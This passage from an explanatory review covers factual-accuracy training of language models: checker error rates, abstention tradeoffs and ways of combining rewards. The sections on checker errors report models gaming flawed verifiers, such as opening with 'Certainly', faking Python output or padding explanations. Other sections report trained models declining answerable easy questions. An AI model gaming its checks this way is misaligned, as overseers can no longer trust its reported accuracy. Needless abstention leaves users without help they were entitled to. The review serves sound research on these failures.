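The truthfulness model alone made replies more precise but greatly reduced their coverage. The checklist alone maintained coverage and hardly affected precision. Using both improved precision and coverage over the base model, but precision was much lower than with the truthfulness model alone.

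The base model is a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the ordinary chat version, scored 61.1% on FActScore without KLCF training, almost the same as the KLCF model. KLCF's clearer advantage is coverage, with 77.6% recall on LongFact against the chat version's 41.2%. When Li and colleagues applied KLCF to the chat version, its FActScore rose to 65.0% and its LongFact recall to 68.6%. In another comparison, starting from a fine-tuned reasoning model, using FActScore as the reward gave a higher FActScore than KLCF (57.6% against 55.7%) but much lower recall on LongWiki (47.2% against 66.3%).

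The prepared tools save a lot of time. A training step took 212 seconds with KLCF as the reward and 1,141 seconds with FActScore. Preparing the tools took about 20 hours on four GPUs, and a 100-step run on 16 GPUs then took almost 26 hours less. Li and colleagues say the tools can be reused for models of other sizes. But the checklist is meant to record what one particular model can recall, and they built separate checklists for their 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. A small model trained on a large model's checklist would be rewarded for stating facts it may never have learned.

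The truthfulness model also makes mistakes. Its 14-billion-parameter version classified 83.5% of claims correctly on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. It works without reference passages, so an error learned in pretraining can persist in both the judge and the model being trained. Li and colleagues trained the judge on Wikipedia verdicts to reduce this risk.

### Labelling the reasoning before writing the answer

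*Only Say What You Know*, a May 2026 paper from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, also uses checks prepared in advance but trains mainly by imitation. The researchers teach a reasoning model to mark each step of its working as reliable or unreliable, then to base its answer on the reliable steps. They call this Calibration-Aware Generation.

To make the training examples, they let the model reason and answer as usual. VeriScore then finds the share of supported claims in each step, and a step counts as reliable if the share is above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. By the usual rule, 0.4 suits a user whom a false step harms two-thirds as much as a true step helps. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften anything that depends on an unreliable step, and is instructed to add nothing new. In 1,000 examples, the rewriting raised factual precision from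 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 judged that the original reasoning and answer fully supported 96% of the rewritten answers.

The model then learns to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. Smaller models go through another stage, in which they write replies and a larger model trained in the same way guides them token by token. The finished model produces its own labels without a search engine, so the outside checks have taught it to estimate what it knows.

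Fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's average precision on five sets of long-form questions from 60.2% to 70.8%, while recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. On biographies, precision rose from 30.7% to 45.6%. The answers also became about 63% shorter in the efficiency test. Teaching the model to decline whole questions cut its average F1 score on these tests from 65.6% to 30.2%, because a reply with no supported claims scores zero.

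### Two papers disagree about the same rewards

Calibration-Aware Generation also reran the VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards as baselines and got very different results. The table shows factual precision on biographies for Qwen3-8B, the starting model in both papers.

| | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 23.8% | 48.3% | 54.2% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | 30.7% | 29.7% | 29.6% |

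One paper reports a gain of 30 percentage points from Binary RAR, and the other reports a loss of one point. *Only Say What You Know* reports an average precision gain of 2.4 points for Binary RAR across its five benchmarks, and almost none for VeriScore. The two rewards had combined F1 scores within a point of each other for all five models tested.

The measures differ, but probably not enough to explain this. Both papers measure the share of claims that the evidence supports, and a model that dropped three-quarters of its false claims should score better on either measure. The training prompts are a more plausible cause. The reruns replaced WildChat with questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues found that Wikipedia refuted about 2.5% of their 14-billion-parameter model's claims on ELI5 questions and 8.8% of its claims on questions built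 from Wikipedia pages. A model trained on ELI5 may get less practice at leaving out doubtful names and dates, a skill it needs for writing biographies.

The strength of the training may also differ. *Only Say What You Know* gives no value of $\beta$ for the reruns, and a strong penalty or a short run would leave a model mostly unchanged, as Qwen3-8B appears to be. Under Binary RAR, Llama-3.1-8B's precision stayed at about 63% while its recall rose from 67.7% to 81.0%, which is more surprising because this reward gives a model no reason to add claims. Llama first needed a warm-up stage to learn to write out its reasoning, and that stage may explain the change if the baseline figures come from before it.

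Each team had more reason to tune its own method than its rivals', and each team's method did better in its own paper. Chen and colleagues have released their code and data, so a third group could rerun Binary RAR with the original prompts and penalty and then switch to ELI5. So far, one group has reported the large improvement on biographies, and the only other group to rerun the method did not reproduce it.

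## Errors in the checker and how models exploit them

Both sides of that dispute used automatic checkers to train their models and to measure the results, so errors in the checkers could affect everything they reported. The case for knowledge feedback assumes that a check against outside sources comes closer to the truth than a rater's opinion. This assumption is safe for short answers with a known reference, but less safe for long ones.

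### How accurate the checkers are

For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator labelled 50 replies from each model for each of three types of factual question. An AI judge gave the same label 98% to 100% of the time.

Claims from longer answers are harder to check. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, such as whether drinking baking soda cures cancer (*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*). Three professional annotators examined up to ten web pages per claim and judged whether the evidence supported it, refuted it or was inconclusive. Six language models then received a long extract from the page the annotators had relied on, and their verdicts matched the annotators' 65% to 75% of the time. The models did better with web pages than from memory. All six were less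 accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side remarks, though for three of them the gap could be due to chance.

The older checkers SAFE and VeriScore do little better than chance on technical research reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 621 claims from such reports and measured accuracies of 55.9% and 52.5%, respectively. VeriScore accepted only 37% of the supported claims, but it was designed for more ordinary questions, so this figure doesn't describe its performance on biographies. The paper's own checker, which reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them, reached 83.4% accuracy but cost about $1.16 per claim. Scoring one GRPO group of eight replies with 30 claims each would cost about $280.

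Experts can also struggle to check claims. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields and hid test claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Since 120 of the 143 test claims contained a planted error, someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI checkers, the specialists reached 90.9%.

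### Where wrong verdicts come from

A more capable checker would fix only some errors, because others arise before it reads anything, such as when the source is out of date. Niwa and colleagues found that 46% of their questions had answers that could change, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has an F1 app. A checker that relies on pages from before the app came out will reject a true answer. Binary RAR is open to this error because it uses web pages saved before training begins.

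Search can also miss existing evidence. One true claim in the Japanese data was that nobody had announced a decision to abolish the ¥1.1 million gift tax exemption in 2024. Few pages report that something didn't happen, and a keyword search may mostly return articles about the rumour. The annotators found a page that said the annual gift tax system would remain, but a checker has to find that page and recognise that it supports the claim. If the checker fails, VeriScore marks the true claim as unsupported, while Binary RAR lets it pass.

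A checker can also misread the right passage, even when the claim should be easy to reject. One answer said that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee, although the reference page says the service is free. The four small open models that Niwa and colleagues tested became much less accurate when shown the full question and answer alongside each claim and its passage, apparently because they treated the surrounding answer as evidence. The share of claims that one Japanese model marked as supported rose from 54% to 93%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed comparatively little. The small models' errors raise concern about Binary RAR, whose checker reads the whole reply at once, although that checker is larger than those models.

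Splitting an answer into claims adds errors. Suppose a model writes, "A post claimed that Japan charges for ambulances. It doesn't." If the splitter extracts "Japan charges for ambulances", the checker will reject a claim that the model never made. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context should matter only if restoring it would change the verdict. The size of the claims also affects the score, as it did with Mary I's parentage. Splitting methods differ widely in how many claims they produce. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites averages from 20.2 to 32.9 per biography.

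Some questions have no settled answer. Reference works differ on whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer, partly because the result depends on where the measurement starts. If the answer key is "the Nile", a checker may reject a reply that correctly explains the disagreement. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous items and wrong labels in the benchmarks for testing fact-checkers. Huang and colleagues found the same problems when they examined their checker's apparent mistakes on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. After they allowed for ambiguous claims and faulty labels, the checker's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%.

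An answer can also pass every check and still mislead. *Beware of deception* (2023) discusses the statement that electronic gadgets are mandatory for an electronic census, which omits that the government will provide them. Suppose someone asks how to prepare for the census, and a model replies that the census requires an electronic device, that many shops sell tablets and that prices vary. Each claim is true, so the answer has 100% factual precision and earns the full reward from Binary RAR, but the reader may buy a tablet they don't need. KLCF's checklist could penalise the omission if the missing fact is on the list.

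Changing the order of true statements can also mislead. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduced MontageLie, a test that rearranges true statements about events to suggest a false chain of cause and effect. A checker that evaluates one claim at a time can't detect this.

### Who decides which sources count

Every factual reward depends on someone's choice of sources. RLFH and KLCF use Wikipedia, while Binary RAR uses whatever Google returns, so Google's ranking largely determines its sources. Niwa and colleagues explicitly limited theirs to 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, registered companies, members of the national newspaper association, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia had cited at least twice on certain topics. They excluded blogs, whose authors are often hard to identify, and two fact-checking sites that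 might have revealed the verdict.

This is a sensible way to check the price of an ambulance, but it is less suitable when an accepted source has an interest in the answer. One question in the data asks whether Japan's consumer agency has recognised the effectiveness of a product called Cleverin. A list that includes company websites can include the maker's advertising as well as the agency's own statements. Twelve of the 85 questions concern nuclear energy, where the government and the power companies are parties to the dispute. Newspapers on the list may provide other views, but the checker still has to choose which page to use.

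Huang and colleagues point out that a text can support a claim that scientific consensus does not, because the text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Replacing user approval with knowledge feedback shifts some of the judgment about which texts to trust from many different people to the developer, so it matters whether outsiders can see the list of sources.

### False alarms in long answers

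Even a small rate of false alarms adds up when one flagged claim fails the whole answer. If a checker wrongly flags each true claim with probability $f$, and these errors are independent, a correct answer with $n$ claims passes with probability $(1-f)^n$.

| Claims in a faultless answer | Passes if $f$ = 5% | Passes if $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
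| 30 | 21% | 74% |

Under such a rule, a model that makes no mistakes can still raise its reward by writing less. A short answer with an error can even pass more often than a long answer without one. Suppose the checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. An answer with four true claims and one false one then passes $0.95^4 \times 0.2$, or about 16%, of the time, slightly more often than a faultless answer with 36 claims.

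But false alarms often occur together. If a search for an obscure person finds nothing, the checker may flag every claim about them. In the extreme case, where it flags either all the claims in a faultless answer or none, 95% of faultless answers pass, regardless of length.

The calculation applies when every separately checked claim must pass. It doesn't apply to rewards that average over claims, such as factual precision, because a faultless answer of any length scores 95% on average. Under RLFH, a false alarm affects the reward for one claim. TruthRL and KARL grade short answers, which usually contain one claim.

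It doesn't directly describe Binary RAR either, because Chen and colleagues' checker doesn't judge claims separately. A longer answer gives that checker more chances to flag a contradiction that isn't there, but the risk doesn't necessarily grow at the rate in the table.

### Why training amplifies systematic errors

How much a wrong verdict harms training depends on whether the model can learn to trigger it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as a keyword.

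Let $\rho^+$ be the share of false answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of true answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, a true answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a false one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If the checker accepts 20% of false answers and rejects 10% of true ones, $J$ is 0.7. Learning is slower than with a perfect checker, for which $J$ is 1, but true answers still receive more reward on average than false ones.

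Now suppose the model can't answer a question correctly and the checker accepts 4% of its false replies. If the errors are random, every false reply earns 0.04 on average, so training doesn't favor one over another. If the accepted 4% all share a phrase that causes the checker to accept them, replies with the phrase earn 1 and the rest earn 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rule from the birthday example raises their share from 4% to about 99.9%. GRPO would sample the phrase fairly soon, since a group of eight replies has a 28% chance of containing it.

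Egashira and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that made errors. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its replies with that word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving too early.

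When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by made-up output. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. The "python" trigger did more harm because the behaviour that came with it kept the model from doing the task.

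### When an imperfect checker is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems and reversed all the test results for some groups of replies. With clean results, the model scored 89.0% on held-out problems. When they reversed 20% of the groups, the score stayed within one percentage point of this, and at 30% within about two. The 95% interval at 20% noise is wide, running from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

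Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, so at 20% noise the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Reversing 10% of individual replies did more damage, lowering the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. In single runs with a language model as the checker, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter model but only 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one.

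Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial noise doesn't model persistent blind spots. Their result is good evidence that a checker can make many unrelated mistakes without ruining training, but it doesn't show that a 20% error rate is safe when the checker keeps making the same mistake.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied checker errors that recur. Programming problems in a widely used set have about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass all of them every time. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with these tests and another with about a hundred stricter tests per problem, using five runs of 400 steps for each. He registered the main analyses in advance.

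The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on held-out problems, the model trained with the strict tests was only 0.20 points better, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points at the 95% level. About 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. Most of the others failed the strict tests for reasons that didn't establish a bug. The model already wrote wrongly rewarded programs before training, and the share of undeserved rewards didn't grow during training. This suggests that the model found no general trick to learn, because a loophole in one problem's tests didn't help it on other problems.

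### When the model learns to exploit the checker

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true reward they could calculate exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing relevant features, such as the user's role. There are 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out which features determined each decision. The model scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained it for 150 steps with the exact score and with several faulty substitutes.

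| What the checker rewarded | Checker's score after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the features that mattered | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Enough features to guarantee the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Not leaving out relevant features | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two checkers in the middle rows didn't penalise irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. With the last checker, nearly every reply had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. Random errors weakened the signal. Using a language model to extract the cited features did no harm. Leaving one important rule out of the checker would have changed about 10% of all decisions, so a single outdated source can have a large effect.

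Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted the type of failure by giving each checker pairs of explanations of known quality. The checker in the second row preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time. Training against it did some damage in all ten replication runs and clear damage in seven, but the amount varied.

Developers rarely have an exact score to compare with. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that watching the training more closely can't make up for this. Suppose a checker accepts 60% of a model's answers and 10% of the accepted answers are false, so 54% of all answers are both right and accepted. If acceptance rises to 70% and the false share of accepted answers rises to 25%, the reward goes up even though the share of answers that are both right and accepted falls to 52.5%.

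Their proof compares two situations with the same checker and the same replies. In one, every accepted reply is true, and in the other, some are false. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so the prompts, replies, rewards and updates are also the same, and no program given only this record can tell the two situations apart. The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a true reply. To distinguish the situations, developers need outside information about which accepted replies are correct. In an experiment with a language model, Moya and colleagues used such information from audits to reverse a decline in correctness.

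### How far this applies to factual answers

Most of this research concerns mathematics, code or formal rules, where researchers can establish the right answer. Gupta and Joshi also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The numbers therefore shouldn't be used as estimates for biographies or medical advice.

The distinction between random and systematic errors should also apply to factual checks, because it follows from how the reward works. A wrong date in one Wikipedia article rewards one false statement but, like a loophole in one of Zhang's problems, teaches no general trick. A rule that accepts anything the retrieved pages don't contradict applies to every question, so a model could learn to invent details too obscure for any page to mention. Binary RAR's results under its stricter evaluation suggest that such invention didn't dominate the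 training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks closer to factual prose. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions with an AI checker that compared each answer with a list of criteria, and a panel of other AI models provided the reference verdicts. When the checker was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time before training, rewards rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. When the checker was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time, the two scores stayed close.

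Gupta and Joshi report that when the weak checker graded answers to medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew from 39% to 65%. Even with a stronger checker, AI judges that compared answers without the list of criteria preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, so some of the fault lay in the criteria.

### Circular evaluation

If the final test uses a checker similar to the one used in training, a model can also exploit the checker without the test revealing it. *Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore for both training and testing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues do too, although they run it with different language models in each. Binary RAR's evaluation is more independent of its reward.

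Suppose a model writes an answer with ten true claims, five about well-known facts and five about obscure ones. If the checker accepts 95% of the well-known claims and 35% of the obscure ones, the answer's measured precision averages 65%. If training removes the obscure claims, measured precision rises to 95%. The original answer contained no false claims, so the apparent 30-point gain only reflects which facts are easy to find.

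*Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic measures misjudge some systems more than others, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a more accurate system. Using a different AI checker helps only if it makes different mistakes, but Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. They also describe an experiment in which a model trained with a reasoning judge learned to write answers that fooled the separate judge the researchers had used as their standard.

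### Defences

Using a different checker for evaluation is the easiest defence, and the medical study shows that it can expose a growing gap, but it doesn't stop the model from exploiting the checker used in training. Strengthening that checker can help, though weaknesses may remain. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers retrained a judge on the phrases that had fooled it, which prevented all eight of the collapses caused by false approvals. A new search then found phrases that still fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

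Developers can also test a checker before training, as Arunkumar and colleagues did. For factual answers, developers could give it pairs of replies in which one contains a planted error, adds irrelevant padding or leaves out a fact that changes the meaning, and count how often it prefers the worse reply. This test covers only the weaknesses that someone thought to include.

Human audits can reveal weaknesses that nobody anticipated, but they are expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators. At that rate, checking every claim from one pass through the questions Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used for GRPO would cost roughly $5.5 million, and checking a random 1% would cost about $55,000. Huang and colleagues' experts did much better when they reviewed an AI checker's evidence, and a wrong AI verdict misled them in only 2.8% of cases. But when both the expert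 and the AI checker started out wrong, which happened in 11.2% of cases, the review never corrected the mistake.

A checker could also abstain when the evidence is inconclusive. Gupta and Joshi's table of remedies includes no such checker, so there is little evidence about how well this works in training. The reward would also need a rule for scoring abstentions. In Song and colleagues' sample, factual precision is 55% if inconclusive claims count as false and about 95% if they are excluded. However, excluding them would encourage a model to add details that nobody can check.

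## The price in helpfulness and user satisfaction

Even with a perfect checker, developers would have to choose how much helpfulness to give up. A model that has learned to abstain when unsure will also decline some questions it would have answered correctly, and many people dislike hearing "I don't know".

Papers on this tradeoff often merge three outcomes: whether an answer helps, whether a judge prefers it, and whether the user is satisfied. If DeepSeek-V3 wrongly says that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July, an AI judge may prefer that answer to "I don't know" and the user may be pleased with it, but it doesn't help someone who needs the correct date.

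A win rate from an AI judge measures only the judge's preference. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues infer from their model's win rate of 54.4% that training did not make it less helpful, but no user rated the replies. After supervised fine-tuning alone, their intermediate model had a win rate of 51.0%, although its replies contained about a quarter fewer supported claims than the original model's. Its factual precision had risen, which may have offset the lost detail, but the win rate doesn't show whether a reader would have been better off.

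### When fewer errors are worth more abstentions

Xu and colleagues measure help by accuracy. They also give a general version of their reliability score, in which a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 represents how much users mind errors:

$$\text{reliability}(\alpha) = \alpha\cdot\text{truthfulness} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{accuracy}$$

Truthfulness is accuracy plus the abstention rate, so the score simplifies to

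$$\text{reliability}(\alpha) = \text{accuracy} + \alpha\cdot\text{abstention rate}$$

A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores $\alpha$, and a wrong answer scores 0. On TriviaQA, RLKF lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 50.1% and raised the abstention rate from 2.3% to 31.8%. The trained model scores higher than the original when $50.1 + 31.8\alpha > 58.9 + 2.3\alpha$, or when $\alpha$ exceeds $8.8/29.5$, about 0.30.

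Per hundred questions, the trained model abstained 29.5 more times and gave 8.8 fewer right answers and 20.7 fewer wrong ones. About 30% of the extra abstentions therefore replaced right answers. If the model had abstained at random, about 60% would have.

For a particular use, $\alpha$ is the abstention threshold, $(a-w)/(c-w)$, where $c$, $a$ and $w$ are now the values to the user of a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. In a trivia game where wrong answers and abstentions both score nothing, $\alpha$ is 0, and the original model scores 58.9 points to the RLKF model's 50.1. If a wrong answer loses half a point, $\alpha$ is 0.33, and the RLKF model scores about 41 points to the original's 39.5.

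Suppose the questions are about drug doses and the models are right equally often. If a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and an abstention does neither, $\alpha$ is 0.9. The RLKF model then scores about −113 points per hundred questions, which is much better than the original model's −290 but worse than the 0 a model would score by declining every question. Abstaining would be worth even more if the user then asked a pharmacist and got the right dose.

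Training to abstain is therefore the best choice only between the break-even value and the trained model's precision. Below that range, the original model is better, and above it, declining everything is better. The table shows this calculation for results from earlier sections.

| Training and test | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Extra abstentions | Trained model is best when α is between |
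|---|---|---|---|
| RLKF, TriviaQA | 8.8 | 29.5 | 0.30 and 0.73 |
| RLKF, arithmetic | 4.2 | 51.7 | 0.08 and 0.73 |
| RLKF, GSM8K | 7.6 | 41.0 | 0.19 and 0.30 |
| TruthRL, Llama from memory | 1.1 | 33.7 | 0.03 and 0.60 |
| Binary RAR, PopQA | 2.4 | 46.8 | 0.05 and 0.40 |
| Binary RAR, GPQA | 4.6 | 26.3 | 0.17 and 0.61 |

Most of these methods are worth the lost answers even if users dislike errors only slightly. The upper limits are a more serious constraint for medical use, because none of the trained models is accurate enough to answer when $\alpha$ is 0.9. The rows cover different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

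### How people rate "I don't know"

Abstention has a very different value when measured by people's immediate ratings. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people in the United States to rate replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false answer to each question in advance, and each participant saw only one reply per question. One group saw no abstentions, and the other groups saw two or four, with or without a short reason, such as the AI having found conflicting information.

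Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then with hallucinations, and least satisfied with abstentions. On a five-point scale, the reported averages imply about 3.8 for a true answer and 3.0 for a hallucination. An abstention without a reason scored 1.2. Participants preferred hallucinations to abstentions even though they rated the hallucinations about 0.8 points less accurate than the true answers.

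If we use these ratings as the values of the three replies, $\alpha$ is about −2.4. A negative $\alpha$ means that replacing a wrong answer with an abstention lowers satisfaction, so no reduction in errors can justify it. If we apply the ratings to the TriviaQA results, average satisfaction would fall from about 3.4 to 2.8 after RLKF, even though the training halved the number of wrong answers. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of questions differ, but it illustrates how a reward based on immediate satisfaction would teach a model to give wrong answers rather than abstain.

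When participants saw two abstentions, giving a reason raised their satisfaction with an abstention from 1.2 to 1.9. When they saw four, it rose only from 1.2 to 1.4, which could have been due to chance. Four abstentions in 18 questions is a rate of 22%. The RLKF model abstains more often than that on TriviaQA, so a brief explanation probably wouldn't make up for its abstentions.

Participants also rated the whole system on 13 items, including trustworthiness, usefulness and whether they intended to use it again, but here the average did not differ significantly between the groups. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

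Nahar and colleagues also found that people did not consider a system's answers more accurate when it sometimes abstained. They conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment. But the abstaining systems in their experiment were not more accurate, since half of the answers were false in every group. A model that abstains mainly when it would be wrong gives more accurate answers, and a user who relies on it for months might notice. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so the experiment is better evidence about first impressions than about how people with a real problem would react.

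*Learning from AVA* (2026) examines people closer to that situation. AVA is an AI assistant for policy and development research, and its users generally welcomed "I don't know" in high-stakes work. Some treated it as a cue to rephrase their question. One user objected that if AVA kept abstaining, "I'm just going to go and use Google." That would reduce AVA's usage, but it might be a good outcome for the user, who may find the answer there.

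### When a hedge helps

A model can also hedge its answer, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it was in autumn". Kim and colleagues (2024) tested such first-person hedges, and later accounts of their experiment conflict. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), the hedges made users' own answers more accurate, but Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, write that accuracy did not improve. According to both, the hedges made people less confident in the model's answers and less willing to rely on them.

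Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment gives a clearer reason why hedges can help. In the task, a person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI with a different view of the puzzle chooses a piece and places it. The researchers showed 210 participants recordings of these exchanges and asked whether the AI had chosen the right piece. With only the AI's usual message to guide them, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell correct placements from wrong ones.

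The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong placements. The share of wrong placements that participants accepted fell to 36%, while they still accepted 74% of the correct ones. But the researchers already knew which placements were wrong. When they instead based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, which identified its mistakes only slightly better than chance, participants deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions.

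The form of the warning also affects how people respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Showing it once for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty about the relations between things in the answer led people to click links or search the web less often, perhaps because they relied on the markings instead.

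Expressed uncertainty helps users when it separates right answers from wrong ones. This supports training methods such as RLCR, which reward a model for stating an accurate probability. A model that learns to hedge everything would lose approval without helping users tell which answers are right.

### Reward models that penalise doubt

If people prefer answers that sound certain, a reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference. For this reason, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) names preference training as one suspected cause of overconfidence.

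In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some right and wrong answers to questions on mathematics and general knowledge. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

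All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Some penalty for hedging a right answer is reasonable, since a direct one is more useful, but that doesn't justify preferring the more confident of two wrong answers. Training a model on these scores would teach it to leave out its doubts when the user needs them.

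Part of the bias is easy to remove. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ before the model calculated its score:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

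Afterwards, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had ranked them wrongly. Their scores on a general benchmark did not fall significantly. The remaining preference for confidence therefore tracked the reward model's knowledge, which is close to the aim of knowledge feedback, but the language model being trained may have different knowledge.

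Xu and colleagues tested outright abstention. On GSM8K, knowledge feedback made their reward model much more likely to score an abstention above a wrong answer. But on questions that the language model always got right, the reward model scored the correct answer above an abstention only 70.6% of the time, down from 95.0%. A reward model that makes this mistake so often will teach the language model to decline some easy questions.

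### Three ways to combine the signals

Developers who want both factual accuracy and approval have to decide how one affects the other. Let $r_{\text{fact}}$ be the factual score and $r_{\text{pref}}$ the preference score, both between 0 and 1. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$r = w\,r_{\text{fact}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{pref}}$$

Meta's three-part reward for long answers adds separate scores together. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) also combines a correctness score with a preference score, because correctness is only one part of a good answer. But when scores are added, a model can make up for a false answer with points from elsewhere. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward for AI agents that added points for consulting sources to points for a correct answer. The agent earned the points for consulting sources even when its answer was wrong, and it is often easier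 to look like a good agent than to answer correctly.

The weights can also be misleading if the two scores vary by different amounts. Suppose four replies get preference scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and only the first passes a fact check, which is worth 1 point. The totals are 3, 4, 6 and 8, so the only true reply comes last. Group-decoupled normalization (GDPO) standardises each score within the group before adding them. The totals become about 0.39, −1.02, −0.13 and 0.76, and the true reply moves up to second place. The false reply with the highest preference score still wins unless the developer also gives the fact check more weight. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that, in image generation, training on either preference or faithfulness to the prompt alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both.

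A gate multiplies the scores instead, so that a reply which fails the fact check gets nothing for being popular:

$$r = r_{\text{fact}}\cdot r_{\text{pref}}$$

A constraint maximises preference while keeping the factual score above a minimum $\tau$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this for safety and implements it as a large penalty, which works the same way for facts:

$$r = r_{\text{pref}} - \lambda\max(0,\ \tau - r_{\text{fact}})$$

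If $\lambda$ is too small, a model can gain more reward from user approval than it loses in penalties. Once the factual score is above $\tau$, raising it further does not directly increase the reward, so whether the remaining errors get corrected depends on the preference score.

The three designs treat the birthday question differently. In this example, users rate any exact date 0.9 and "I don't know" 0.2. The fact check scores the true date and an abstention 1, and a wrong date 0. The parameters are $w = 0.5$, $\lambda = 10$ and $\tau = 0.7$.

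| Design | True date | "I don't know" | Wrong date | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 30% |
| Gate | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 22% |
| Constraint | 0.90 | 0.20 | −6.10 | 90% |

The gate encourages more guessing here than the weighted sum does. It takes away the reward for a wrong date, but it also multiplies the score for abstaining by the users' low rating, so the model has little to lose by guessing. Under the constraint, the model must be much more certain before answering is worthwhile, because the penalty takes the score for a wrong date far below zero. As a result, a model that is right less than 90% of the time may stop answering, as in the collapses that Bottman and Oblomkov studied.

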